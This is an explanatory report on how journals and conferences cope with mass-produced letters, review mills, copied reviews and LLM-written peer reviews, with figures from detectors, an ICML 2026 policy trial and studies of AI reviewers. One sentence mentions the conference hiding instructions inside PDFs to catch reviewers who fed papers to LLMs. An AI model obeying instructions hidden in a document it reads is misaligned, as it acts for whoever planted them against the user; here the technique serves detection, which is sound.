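*Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* received 43 letters in half a year and flagged 21 of them for suspected AI use. At the earlier example's average of 110 minutes per letter, the 43 letters would take up about 79 hours of other people's time. The 21 flags are a less reliable guide to how many letters were mass-produced, because a flagged letter could come from a surgeon who had a sound objection and asked an LLM to tidy the English.

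Morley and colleagues describe how they recognised the PRiMER letter that repeated a paper's own stated limitations. It arrived a few weeks after the paper, and the editor in chief noticed it because it was more cutting than letters about reviewed papers usually are. The writers had signed a declaration that they had not used generative AI, but three detectors estimated that AI had written between 46% and 100% of the text. The editors then checked the writers' profiles on ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier and a list of works, and found nearly 100 highly critical letters across many fields and research methods.

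The profiles seem to have been the strongest evidence of mass production, since the detectors disagreed and an honest critic can also repeat a limitation that the paper itself states. People who try to spot AI text by eye do even worse than detectors. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, human raters correctly identified how a text had been written only 19% of the time.

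Letters were a nuisance to screen long before they could be mass-produced. In *An interview with Steven J. Lindauer*, the editor of *The Angle Orthodontist* says he spent a disproportionate amount of time on a few letters, compared with about 1,000 article submissions a year. Each letter needed a fact check, and there was no system of outside review to share the work. Lindauer also had to judge whether a writer had raised an interesting issue or was "just trying to get attention".

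### What a letter is worth to its writer

A letter counts as an indexed publication and appears on its writer's CV under the journal's name, just as a research paper would. Maier argues that a person or a screening program scanning a CV for journal names and publication counts may not distinguish a comment from an original study. Letters can also be easier to publish. *The Lancet*, for example, does not usually send them for peer review. Maier calls an operation that exploits this a "letter mill". Unlike paper mills, which have to invent data or sell authorship, a letter mill gets its material free from other people's published work.

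Letters also cost little to publish. Retraction Watch's *Meet the author who has published more than 500 letters* (2023) is an interview with Viroj Wiwanitkit, whose name was on 543 items PubMed indexed in twelve months. The vast majority were letters, many only a paragraph long, on subjects from monkeypox to knee replacement. Wiwanitkit denied making any money from them and held that a short text can contain a good idea. Wiwanitkit also explained that most of the junior colleagues involved came from poor Asian countries and could not afford the fees journals charge for full papers, while letters are usually free to publish. A system that charges for research but prints criticism free of charge will get more criticism from people without grants, and some of it will be worth having.

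Citations can be a further reward. A researcher commenting beneath the interview described receiving a letter whose two authors had misunderstood the researcher's paper and cited another of their own letters in support. That earlier letter had already been cited in four more, and the pair had published 112 letters in six months. The journal had accepted the new letter within two days of the paper appearing online, and would print a reply only if it didn't mention this pattern. The researcher declined to reply, partly to avoid giving the letter another citation. This is one person's account, but the incentive it describes would exist whether or not the letters influenced science.

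Pandey treats Wiwanitkit as a case from before AI, which is only partly right, because ChatGPT had been available for about eight of the twelve months ending in July 2023. Still, Wiwanitkit reported writing and working for four hours every day, or about 2.7 hours for each of the 543 items, which is plenty of time to write a paragraph by hand. The later pace was similar. Predatory Publishing's *Why (and how) would somebody write more than a letter every day* (2024) counted 414 letters in the Scopus database for 2023 and 345 for 2024 by mid-August. It stresses that it has no evidence of wrongdoing.

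The reward, the single-paragraph format and the very high output probably predate LLMs, but beginners now appear able to reach that output more quickly. Wiwanitkit had been publishing for some thirty years, had worked with other prolific authors, and recalled having more than a thousand drafts rejected early on. The writer who published 234 letters in 2024 had published none the year before.

### Signs in the text and in the record

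Editors can look for signs of mass production in the letter, its authors' records, and the journal's submissions, but each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Quick check | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The letter repeats limitations the paper already states | Search the paper's discussion section | The writer thinks the authors understated them |
| The statistical complaints are generic | Ask whether the paragraph would fit another paper unchanged | Many papers do share the same fault |
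| The references do not support the claims | Read the abstracts of the one or two that matter most | The writer misread a paper or mixed up two citations |
| The argument needs an assumption that the paper does not make | Ask the writer where the paper makes it | The paper is unclear on the point |
| The authors suddenly publish across unrelated fields | Search PubMed and ORCID for every author | An author is a statistician, or shares a name with someone else |
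| Similar letters arrive close together | Compare recent submissions by date and institution | A class wrote them, or the paper has an obvious flaw |

The fourth sign comes from an example in Maier. A critic notices a detail that the paper does not spell out, makes an assumption about the data, and has an AI derive the consequences. The equations may all be correct, but the objection fails if the assumption is false for that study. Mathematical detail makes this hard to see, so an editor should look for the assumption before working through the derivation.

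These signs come mostly from the experience of editors and authors who received bad letters, and neither Pandey nor Morley and colleagues report how often good letters show them too. Pandey's example of a critic who questioned model fit in a purely descriptive study comes from a commentary on a paper that Pandey co-wrote. Pandey therefore has a personal stake in calling the complaint irrelevant, though that judgement may well be right.

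An editor can sensibly start with the references, because they help show whether the criticism is right as well as how the writer produced it. In the malaria case, an editor could have checked two citations against two abstracts without understanding the design of the trial. If a reference central to the argument does not support it, the editor can return the letter and ask for a correct source, which an honest writer who mixed up two papers can supply in minutes.

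The editor next checks the letter for complaints that are generic or that repeat limitations the paper already states. Suppose the rare-tumour study had already acknowledged its wide confidence intervals. The editor can ask the critic which conclusion the width undermines. If the critic answers that the study recommends a new operation based on an interval that includes the possibility of no benefit, the criticism is now specific and the letter is worth forwarding to the authors. If the critic doesn't answer, the authors never have to see the letter.

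It is best to read a letter before checking its writer's record of past letters, at least when there is time to read everything. An editor who has just seen that someone wrote 84 letters on 58 topics will find it hard to read the 85th fairly. A letter that points out a checkable error should go forward whatever its writer's record. The record matters most when a letter is vague and nobody can settle its claims quickly. An editor can reasonably ask an unknown writer for more detail but reject such a letter from someone who has written dozens like it, because the earlier letters are evidence of how much study probably went into this one.

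Credentials deserve less weight than they usually get. Retraction Watch's *A student claimed to have a Ph.D. in at least eight letters* (2026) describes a master's student who published at least 35 letters in a year, on subjects from intensive care to breast cancer. *JAMA Oncology* and *JAMA Pediatrics* each retracted a letter because of the false degree, not the content. The student described the degree as a mistake and did not answer questions about AI use. Many of the letters' titles combined a short question in quotation marks with a phrase such as "Reconsidering Data Quality". Any editor who searched for the student's name could have seen these titles and the range of subjects, but the false degree looked reassuring.

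### Pandey's thresholds

Pandey proposes to turn the record into numbers. An author's correspondence counts as abnormally prolific if two conditions hold:

- the author published more than 10 letters in their first year of writing letters; and
- over the author's career, letters outnumber original peer-reviewed studies by more than 5 to 1.

Pandey suggests a simpler rule for everyday screening, in which the submission system would read the corresponding author's ORCID record and flag anyone with 10 or more letters in a year. The two tests flag different people, as four cases show. Wiwanitkit is real, and the other three are invented.

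| Writer | Two-part definition | Ten-a-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| A trainee with 11 letters in a first year and 2 original papers | Flagged | Flagged |
| An established biostatistician with 12 letters a year and 60 original papers | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Wiwanitkit, with 414 letters in 2023, long after a first year | Probably not flagged | Flagged |
| A newcomer who sent out 50 letters this month and has published none | Not flagged | Not flagged |

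The definition targets beginners, so it fits the prolific debutantes well but would probably miss the most famous serial letter writer. It is also hard on trainees, because anyone who has not yet published an original study exceeds every ratio with their first letter and is then judged only on the number of letters. Supervisors often encourage trainees to write letters as practice in critical reading, and trainees are the most likely to have many letters and few studies.

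The ten-a-year rule flags established writers, including honest ones. A biostatistician who reads trials for a living may find the same error in a dozen specialties and write a dozen similar letters. The high output, unrelated fields and repeated statistical complaint look much like mass production, but the complaint is correct and the letters show where each analysis goes wrong.

The share of flagged letters that are honest depends heavily on how common mass-produced letters are at the journal. Suppose a check flags 80% of mass-produced letters and 5% of honest ones. If a journal receives 200 letters and 40 are mass-produced, the check will flag 32 of those and 8 honest ones, so one flagged letter in five is honest. If only 4 of the 200 are mass-produced, it will flag about 3 of those and 10 honest ones. An editor who automatically rejected flagged letters would then reject about three honest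 letters for every mass-produced one.

Pandey anticipates this and wants the flag to lead only to a closer reading by an editor. The editor should dismiss the flag if the letter engages in detail with the full text, contains a new analysis of the data, or comes from someone with verifiable training in the field. The first two tests work well for the biostatistician and the careful trainee, because they concern what is in the letter. The third is less useful, and elsewhere Pandey would go further and require every commentator to document expertise in the clinical area. That would exclude a bookkeeper who notices that the percentages in a table add up to 108. Pandey would also have writers declare that they have read the whole paper, but the PRiMER letter's writers had already signed one declaration that their editors came to disbelieve.

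The counts are also easy to get around. Pandey's rule checks only the corresponding author, so a group of five could take turns in that role and publish 45 letters a year without any of them reaching ten. Researchers maintain their own ORCID records and can leave letters out. Because the system counts published letters, it is also slow to detect a sudden burst of submissions. Publishers could detect the burst sooner by counting submissions across all their journals, but they would have to count every named author and avoid merging the records of different people who share a name, such as Wang.

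## Finding copied, traded and machine-written peer reviews

Chaccour could count one physician's letters because journals print letters under their writers' names. Most journals keep peer reviews confidential, so a reviewer can send the same report to forty editors and each will see only one copy. Most of what outsiders know about copied reviews comes from the minority of journals that publish reviews alongside papers.

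### From selling papers to supplying reviews

A paper mill is a business that produces fake or low-value papers and sells authorship of them. Yagmur Ozturk, a researcher interviewed in Berroir (2026), *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés* ("If publishers do nothing, they will soon be overwhelmed"), said that mills also sell citations and help with visa applications. Ozturk and three colleagues searched for mills' offers of papers in the conference proceedings of the IEEE, a large engineering society. They expected about a hundred offers and found nearly 4,000.

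Some buyers are under heavy pressure to publish. Undark's *In a Tipster’s Note, a View of Science Publishing’s Achilles Heel* (2023) describes an operation that took bulk orders from researchers in countries such as China and Taiwan, where doctoral students and hospital doctors need papers to advance. But many buyers already have good jobs. In *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, Abalkina and Kleiner traced one of Europe's largest mills, Tanu.pro, through the unusual email addresses it created to submit papers, and found 1,517 papers in 380 journals, with more than 4,500 authors. In a sample of 77 of them, 44% of authors held senior posts such as professor or head of department, compared with 30% in similar papers without signs of a mill.

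Estimates of the whole trade are rough. Abalkina and Kleiner cite 400,000 papers from mills, of which journals have retracted or corrected only about one in seven. A screening study published in the *BMJ* in 2026 flagged about 10% of cancer papers as possible mill products. EMJ's *10% of Cancer Research May be Fake* notes that a flagged paper is not necessarily fraudulent, though its headline makes this easy to miss.

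Paper mills have to get their papers past reviewers, and as journals grew more watchful, mills increasingly tried to control the reviewing. Some suggest reviewers to the journal and then answer the invitations themselves. For Better Science (2025) describes networks of fake reviewers that impersonate real scientists, using email addresses nearly identical to the real ones. The operation Undark described proposed special issues to dozens or even hundreds of journals. Journals that agreed sometimes appointed members of the scheme as guest editors, who could then write the reviews as well as answer them.

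Editors can be involved too. In a 2025 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Richardson and colleagues describe mills as brokers in a wide network of cooperating editors and authors. Slashdot's *Retraction-Prone Editors Identified at Megajournal PLoS ONE* reports the study's finding that 45 editors handled 1.3% of PLoS ONE's articles but more than 30% of those it later retracted. Some may only have been careless, although 25 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

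Weaker signs of the same kind are much more common. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 papers from two publishers were handled by an editor who had previously worked with an author, in breach of the journal's rules. In a small field, an editor may have worked with nearly everyone competent to write the paper, so a breach justifies little more than a look at the reviews.

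Patterns may also not be enough evidence for a journal to act on. Abalkina and Kleiner judged that, under the Committee on Publication Ethics guidelines, journals could not retract 20 of the 77 sampled Tanu.pro papers, because a suspicious email address was the only thing wrong with them. Copied reviews are similarly hard to act on, because each one on its own looks like the work of a busy reviewer.

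### How a review mill works

A review mill is a group that files templated peer reviews, usually to demand citations of its members' work. María de los Ángeles Oviedo-García, a marketing professor at the University of Seville, found the first well-documented one by following up a sentence in a review published beside a paper in the *Journal of Clinical Medicine*. The reviewer wrote that the authors "should cite recently published articles such as", followed by two papers that the reviewer had co-written. According to Chemistry World, searching for the same sentence elsewhere led her to 85 very similar reports in 23 MDPI journals, written between August 2022 and October 2023. The reports shared phrases and typos, and the ten reviewers had all worked together at some point.

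The scheme starts with an invitation to review, which can come from an editor who belongs to the group or is friendly with it. In *The Extortionists*, Oviedo-García describes an editor who handled 31 articles on which the assigned reviewers generally demanded citations. They asked for citations to 79 papers in all, and the editor had co-written 35 of them. Oviedo-García suspects that the editor chose reviewers from among frequent co-authors, but the published reports don't show who invited whom. Invitations can also result from authors suggesting their own reviewers, which mills exploit by using fake names.

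Some members may not need help getting invitations, because editors are short of reviewers and will keep inviting somebody who always accepts and answers quickly. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* found 741 early-career researchers who had each recorded more than 250 reviews in three years, or about one every four days. Some journals' reviews may appear twice in the records, but few people could read papers carefully at that rate while doing their own research. About half of the 741 had co-authored a paper with somebody whose record suggested bought authorship, though this is a loose connection.

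The report comes next, and it has to suit any paper. In *Trouble at t' (review) mill* (2025), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, reproduces a typical opening: "The title of the manuscript is not impressive so rewrite the title." The template also includes requests for more findings in the abstract and fewer keywords. One group of biophysicists had to respond to a reviewer who wanted them to add information already in their article and correct information that was not in it.

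Many templates are friendlier than this. *The world's laziest peer reviewer* (Richardson, 2025) reprints a 300-word report on a bladder cancer paper. The reviewer praised the figures, had nothing to add on the methods, and recommended publication after some revisions. The reviewer also asked the authors to say more about their study's limitations and how the field might develop over the next five years. These requests are hard to object to, and an author can satisfy them in an afternoon without changing anything important.

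The report also asked for five more citations, "only for a matter of consistency". The group writes these reviews to get such citations. Pasting the template takes a few minutes, and each author who complies can give the group several. Citations are valuable enough that paper mills manufacture them in other ways too. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports on an analysis of over 33,000 cancer articles, which found that the suspect papers had unusually many citations and few readers.

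Reviewers demanded citations long before anyone described a review mill. Wren, Valencia and Kelso (2019), in *Reviewer-coerced citation*, report that the journal *Bioinformatics* banned a reviewer who had asked for an average of 35 extra citations per review, about 90% of them to the reviewer's own papers. Such requests are fairly easy to notice when they come from one reviewer, but harder when a group shares them out, because each review can then ask for a handful of papers by several different people.

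### Why authors comply

In *Gaming the peer review system*, published in March 2026, Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop measured how often authors comply when reviewers ask for citations. They searched the internet for phrases from one templated report in gynaecological oncology and found 195 reports on 170 articles. In 186 of the reports, the reviewer suggested citing papers by a member of the network. Authors complied in 142 of the articles, or 84%. Five members of the network had editorial roles.

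The team compared the 195 reports with 59 reviews of the same articles by other people, in which templated text and citation recommendations were rare. The search method partly explains why the template was rare in those reviews, because the team had used its phrases to find the network. The citation demands are stronger evidence, because 95% of the 195 reports contained one even though they were not selected for it.

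Authors usually add the citations a reviewer requests, because a citation takes only a sentence and arguing with the reviewer might get the paper rejected. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* examined more than 37,000 reviews at four journals that publish every version of an article and name the reviewers. In 441 cases, a reviewer whom the first version had not cited asked for a citation of their own work. These reviewers approved the second version 92% of the time when it cited their work and 76% of the time when it did not.

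The gap of 16 percentage points may overstate the effect of the citation. Authors who add a reference may also have fixed everything else the reviewer asked for, and the researchers made this comparison without matching the articles. But even if a citation raises the chance of approval by only five points, adding it is worthwhile whenever

cost of adding the citation < 0.05 × value of getting the paper accepted.

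Most authors would value an accepted paper at several weeks of work, and 5% of one month is about a day. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the introduction takes five minutes. In one article published in 2024, the researchers resisted by stating that they were citing thirteen references because the reviewers had strongly requested it, "although they are completely irrelevant to the present work".

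An editor could break this bargain by telling authors that they need not add the references. Banning all requests for citations to a reviewer's own work would go too far, because editors choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, and a reviewer's own paper is sometimes the one the authors missed. The four journals in the study tell reviewers to explain why they want their own work cited. An honest reviewer can do this in one sentence, but a reviewer with a template would need a different explanation for each paper.

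A review mill also harms authors who never knew about it. Bishop went back to 84 affected MDPI papers about 17 months after the publisher had promised to deal with them. MDPI had taken no visible action on 46, posted notices on 13, and deleted the tab showing the reviews on two. It had corrected the other 23, typically by removing the templated review, which had taken perhaps ten minutes to write, and the citations the reviewer had demanded. This left some papers one review short of the two that MDPI requires, so the publisher had to find new reviewers, some of whom wanted substantial changes to articles published two or three years earlier. A few authors revised their papers and others refused.

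### Searching for copied text

Oviedo-García and Richardson found their first cases by typing suspicious phrases into Google. Richardson then downloaded the published reviews of more than 35,000 articles in six medical journals and searched them for the same phrases and requested citations. Through this and manual searches, the two catalogued 104 articles with at least one report from the apparent mill. Several people had signed reports containing the same text, so checking each reviewer's reports only against one another would have missed part of the pattern.

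Such a search only finds templates that somebody has already noticed. Labbé, Hubert and colleagues, in *Evidence of Use of Template-Based Peer Review Reports*, instead compared 148,159 reports with one another, about five-sixths of them from MDPI journals. They used two measures, leaving out common words such as "the":

- Between 8% and 12% of reports, depending on the dataset, shared a sequence of at least ten words with another report.
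- Between 0.5% and 1.3% were highly similar to another report as a whole. Their cosine similarity was above 0.75, on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means the same words in the same proportions.

The tenfold difference between the two results matters because many honest reviewers reuse a paragraph. A statistician who always asks for confidence intervals may paste the same request for years, and the authors benefit each time. A report that matches another almost entirely is harder to defend, since two papers rarely have all the same faults. Labbé and colleagues read the reports that shared more than a hundred words and found very generic passages, sometimes under different reviewers' names. They treat this as evidence of templates and leave open how many of the reviewers belonged to mills.

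A publisher can also run the comparison on confidential reports. *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* (Holst, 2026) describes a checker that the physics publisher IOP has applied to about half a million reports dating back to 2020. In nearly 2,500 of them, more than 60% of the text closely matched other reviews. That is about 0.5%, the same as Labbé's lowest figure for near-copies, although the two methods differ.

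When the checker flags a report, IOP's research integrity team investigates. The team discards duplicates, and the editors appoint new reviewers. The investigation is worthwhile because some duplicates are innocent. If one journal rejects a paper and the authors send it unchanged to another, a reviewer who receives it twice can reasonably send the same criticisms. Comparing the two manuscripts would quickly show whether this had happened.

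According to IOP, review mills often work for paying customers who want citations. In the cases Oviedo-García documented, the beneficiaries were mostly the reviewers themselves and their co-authors. Either way, the text is the easiest part of the scheme to change. An LLM can write a new report for every manuscript, mention its actual methods, and add the same five citations. Counting which papers a reviewer keeps recommending would still catch this, even though a duplicate checker would not.

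### How many reviews are machine-written

Publishers have begun to act on reviews that look machine-written. By May 2026, PLOS had attached editorial notes or expressions of concern to 55 articles after analysing their reviews for AI-generated content. Like MDPI's corrections, these notices affect authors who may not have known how their reviewers worked.

The best figures on how common machine-written reviews are come from machine learning conferences, which review full papers as journals do and often publish the reviews. Pangram, a company that makes a detector of AI-generated text, estimated that LLMs fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, one of the largest of these conferences. An earlier study of several computer science conferences estimated that LLMs had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text.

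Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, has since applied two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, to several hundred thousand reviews. These are the percentages that each detector flagged:

| Reviews | MELD | GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| ICML 2026, accepted papers | 51.5% | 30.2% |
| PLOS journals, 2024–26 | 31.4% | 22.9% |
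| F1000 journals, 2024–26 | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| Copernicus journals, 2024–26 | 21.3% | 6.9% |

MELD and GigaCheck agreed closely about ICLR in 2025, but for ICLR 2027 MELD flags 63% of reviews and GigaCheck flags 17%. They differ partly because MELD also flags about 40% of human reviews that an LLM has merely polished, while GigaCheck flags 8% of them and misses many reviews that an LLM wrote from scratch. The share of ICLR 2027 reviews in which an LLM chose the criticisms could therefore be well below 63% or well above 17%. In the journals outside machine learning that Gusev sampled, both detectors flagged a smaller share of reviews than at ICML.

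### Two policies at ICML 2026

A detector can estimate how many reviewers use LLMs, but not how this affects the papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026, a conference with 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers. The conference had two policies. The conservative one prohibited any use of LLMs in reviewing. The permissive one allowed reviewers to use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to ask it for strengths, weaknesses, questions or a draft.

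Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. The researchers randomly moved a tenth of the other 16,877 papers to the conservative policy. Comparing that tenth with the rest shows what happens to a paper under each policy. It slightly understates the difference, because papers under the permissive policy could also have some reviewers under the conservative one.

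The researchers separately randomised 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed both. They then compared the two groups on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each, so differences between papers could not affect the result.

The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the conservative policy and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviewers were equally confident under both policies. Permissive reviews were about 7% longer in the comparison of papers and 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers.

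Area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee the reviewers, rated the reviews of permissive papers slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the length of the reviews, and an earlier experiment had shown that padding a review with useless text makes people rate it more highly. When the researchers compared reviewers judging the same paper, they found no difference in quality.

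Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the result harder to interpret. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of respondents under the conservative policy admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. The conference had already used instructions hidden in the PDFs to catch some offenders. The survey excluded them, and only about 7% of reviewers answered it, so the true rates could be quite different.

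The researchers also ran Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews by the randomised reviewers. It classified 48% as human-written under the conservative policy and 35% under the permissive one. If the policy affected scores only through this difference of 13 percentage points, the difference in scores between the policies would be about an eighth of the effect of having an LLM write some of a review. The confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.07 to 0.07. On that assumption, the interval for the effect of LLM writing is about eight times as wide, or roughly half a point in either direction, which could easily decide a borderline paper.

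The result is more reassuring about ordinary assistance. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some use of an LLM, 69 percentage points more than under the conservative policy. The uses they mentioned most often were polishing their own text and then understanding the paper. If the randomised reviewers behaved similarly, the effect of such help on scores is probably no more than a tenth of a point, so a conference can allow it without much fear of distorting its decisions. Organisers can learn much less from the trial about reviewers who let an LLM find the faults, since both policies prohibited that.

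Similar scores and acceptance rates also don't show that the reviews contained equally good criticism. Area chairs rated how good a review seemed, but nobody checked whether its points were correct or whether two reviewers of a paper had found different problems.

### When reviewers find the same problems

Gusev's study measures whether reviewers find different problems. Critique overlap is the number of problems that two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list:

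overlap = problems in both reviews / problems in the shorter review.

Suppose one reviewer lists four problems, another lists ten, and two problems appear in both lists. The overlap is 2/4, or 50%. If the first reviewer had listed only the two shared problems, the overlap would be 100%. Because short lists can raise the overlap even when the number of shared problems stays the same, Gusev repeated the analysis comparing only pairs of reviews with the same list lengths.

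Gusev applied the formula to hundreds of thousands of reviews by having an LLM list the problems in each review, with a quotation for each. The LLM then grouped the problems that the authors could answer with a single fix. Missing comparisons with two different methods count as two problems, while "no comparison with method X" and "why is X not among the baselines?" count as one. Gusev averaged the overlap across all pairs of reviews of a paper, and then across papers.

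At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Both figures come from the discussion phase, after reviewers filed their reports and before final decisions. From 2020 to 2025 the overlap was between about 9% and 11%, but those figures come from final reviews and are less comparable.

The change looks smaller as a count of problems:

| ICLR, average per paper | 2026 | 2027 |
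|---|---|---|
| Problems in one review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Problems shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different problems found by three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems added by a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

The share of problems in a third review that were new fell from 85% in 2026 to about 75% in 2027. Reviewers of the same paper still mostly make different criticisms, but the number of new problems per review fell by 0.66 in a single year, a large drop compared with the small changes in most earlier years.

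Gusev also compared reviews of the same paper. At ICLR 2026 and 2027, two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. The gap was 3.0 points in 2024 and 2025, and it also appeared at the other conferences and in the journals taken together. Because both pairs of reviews are of the same paper, the gap cannot be due to some papers having a glaring fault that everyone notices.

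Several checks rule out simpler explanations. LLM style does little to make reviews easier to match. When Gusev had an LLM polish pairs of human reviews written before 2023, their overlap rose by only 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline of their points raised it by 0.9. The detector also does not seem to favour reviewers who always make common complaints. When Gusev flagged the highest-scoring 45% of reviews from before ChatGPT, the flagged pairs overlapped no more than the others, and in 2020 they overlapped less. Repeating the whole analysis with three other LLMs on a smaller sample also showed a rise at ICLR from 2026 to 2027, of between 7.9 and 9.6 points.

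These checks make it likely that the rise is real, but they don't prove that LLMs caused it. Nobody randomly assigned reviewers to use LLMs, and reviewers who rely on one may also be more hurried or know less about the topic. A hurried reviewer might pick the most obvious problems with or without an LLM. The flags are also a poor guide to what a reviewer did, since a flagged review may contain the reviewer's own points in polished English.

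Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If overlap had risen by the same amount for every pair, the total would have gone up by 3.7 percentage points instead of 9.3. The remaining 5.6 percentage points are associated with flagged reviews. The rise among unflagged reviews may come from some reviewers rewording comments from an LLM, which no text detector would catch. Another possible cause is that ICLR replaced the review form's box for "weaknesses" with one for "critical weaknesses" in 2027, and reviewers who concentrate on the most serious problems may well choose the same ones.

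The ICML trial could help answer the question, because its organisers assigned policies at random. The public reviews don't show which policy each reviewer had, but the organisers could calculate the overlap for the two groups. If LLMs reduce the variety of criticism, pairs of reviewers under the permissive policy should overlap more, although the difference might be small with so much rule-breaking.

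### What an editor loses

An editor who invites three reviewers hopes that one will notice what the others miss. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting a paper's fatal flaw. Three independent reviewers have a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of all missing it. If two of them submit the same LLM's criticisms, and the LLM is as good as a human reviewer, the editor still receives three reports but has only two independent readers, and the chance of missing the flaw rises to 25%. If all three submit them, it rises to 50%. A better LLM would do less harm, and one with a 90% chance of spotting the flaw would do slightly better alone than the three independent reviewers.

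Agreement between reviewers also becomes weaker evidence when their reviews share a source. Suppose a reviewer makes a particular complaint half the time when it is justified and a tenth of the time when it is not. Before reading any reviews, the editor thinks the complaint is as likely to be justified as not. One review that makes the complaint raises the odds that it is justified to 5 to 1, a second independent one raises them to 25 to 1, and a third to 125 to 1. If all three reviews came from the same model output, the odds are still 5 to 1, but the editor sees three reviewers agree and will probably side with them against the authors.

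Real reviews fall between these extremes. Even pairs of flagged reviews at ICLR 2027 overlapped by only 27.5% on average. The conference could restore the lost variety by inviting more reviewers. Three reviews now find about 0.94 fewer different problems than in 2026. If a fourth review adds about five, ICLR would need to add one to roughly a fifth of papers, or around 7,600 extra reviews for the 40,559 papers in the sample. The extra reviewers would have to come from a pool that is already too small.

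An editor with three reports can more quickly count the different problems they raise instead of the reviewers who mention each one. A complaint that appears in all three reports deserves a check against the paper before the editor treats it as settled, especially if no reviewer points to a particular table or step. A specific problem that only one reviewer raises deserves at least as much attention, because it may be the only thing in the reports that a second reader would have missed.

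## Judging whether a fluent criticism is right

An editor who has listed the different problems raised in three reports still has to find out which are real. Fluent writing is little help, because an LLM can write clearly about a fault the paper doesn't have.

### Four questions about a criticism

It helps to ask four separate questions:

- Is it true? The fault has to exist in the paper.
- Is it supported? The critic has to give a passage, calculation or source that backs the claim.
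- Does it matter? If the claim is true, at least one of the paper's conclusions should change or weaken.
- Is it new? The authors, another reviewer or an earlier letter may already have made the point.

A criticism can pass some of these tests and fail others. The malaria letter failed the test of support because the research it cited had not shown resistance to the drug. The complaint about wide confidence intervals in a study of a rare tumour is true but may not matter. The PRiMER letter raised real limitations, but the paper had already stated them.

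Whether a criticism is true is often the slowest question to answer, so it can help to check first whether it would change the conclusion. Suppose a letter says that a trial mishandled the missing data of 12 patients out of 900. The authors might need a day with the original records to find out whether that's true. They need only ten minutes to assume the worst outcome for all 12 patients in the treatment group and recalculate the main result. If the conclusion holds, the complaint may still call for a correction, but it isn't urgent.

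### What 45 scientists found

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists worked in the papers' fields and spent 469 hours on the task. Some criticisms came from human reviewers in the journals' first round of review. The rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had access to the manuscript, supplementary files, code and web search.

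The scientists rated significance only for criticisms they considered correct, and evidence only for those that were also at least marginally significant. The last column gives the share of all criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Well supported | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
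| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The LLMs were wrong about twice as often as the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more significant. Part of that advantage may come from the instructions, which limited each LLM to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and made about nine each. Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter test for the LLMs, but it probably helped the LLMs on significance, because a reviewer who can name only five faults will leave out trivial ones such as typos.

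Of the LLMs' criticisms, 26% matched nothing in the human reviews. Of these, the scientists judged 82% correct, and 48% passed all three tests. So about one in eight of all the LLMs' criticisms was both new and fully useful (0.26 × 0.48 ≈ 0.125). The average LLM review contained 4.2 criticisms, so an editor would get roughly one such point from every two reviews. This is a real benefit, even though the three LLMs repeated one another far more than humans did.

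The scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two of them independently judged each of 908 criticisms, and the reported figures imply that both called 743 correct and about 36 wrong, and that they disagreed about the other 129. The 36 are fewer than a quarter of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist called wrong. The two scientists chose the same level of significance 60% of the time. An editor who hears from one expert that a criticism is wrong should therefore ask why, and a good answer will usually point to a place in the paper.

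One such answer concerned a paper on future air quality in China. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the paper ignored a known bias in climate models, and the scientist replied with the line numbers where the paper corrected for it. Of the scientists' 260 comments on the LLMs' weaknesses, 37 mentioned this kind of mistake. It is common enough that an editor should search the paper and its supplement before forwarding any claim that something is missing.

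The most frequent weakness, found in 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because the research centre CERN keeps such material internally. An outsider might reasonably object to that custom, but the objection would apply to the whole field and would do little to help an editor judge this paper.

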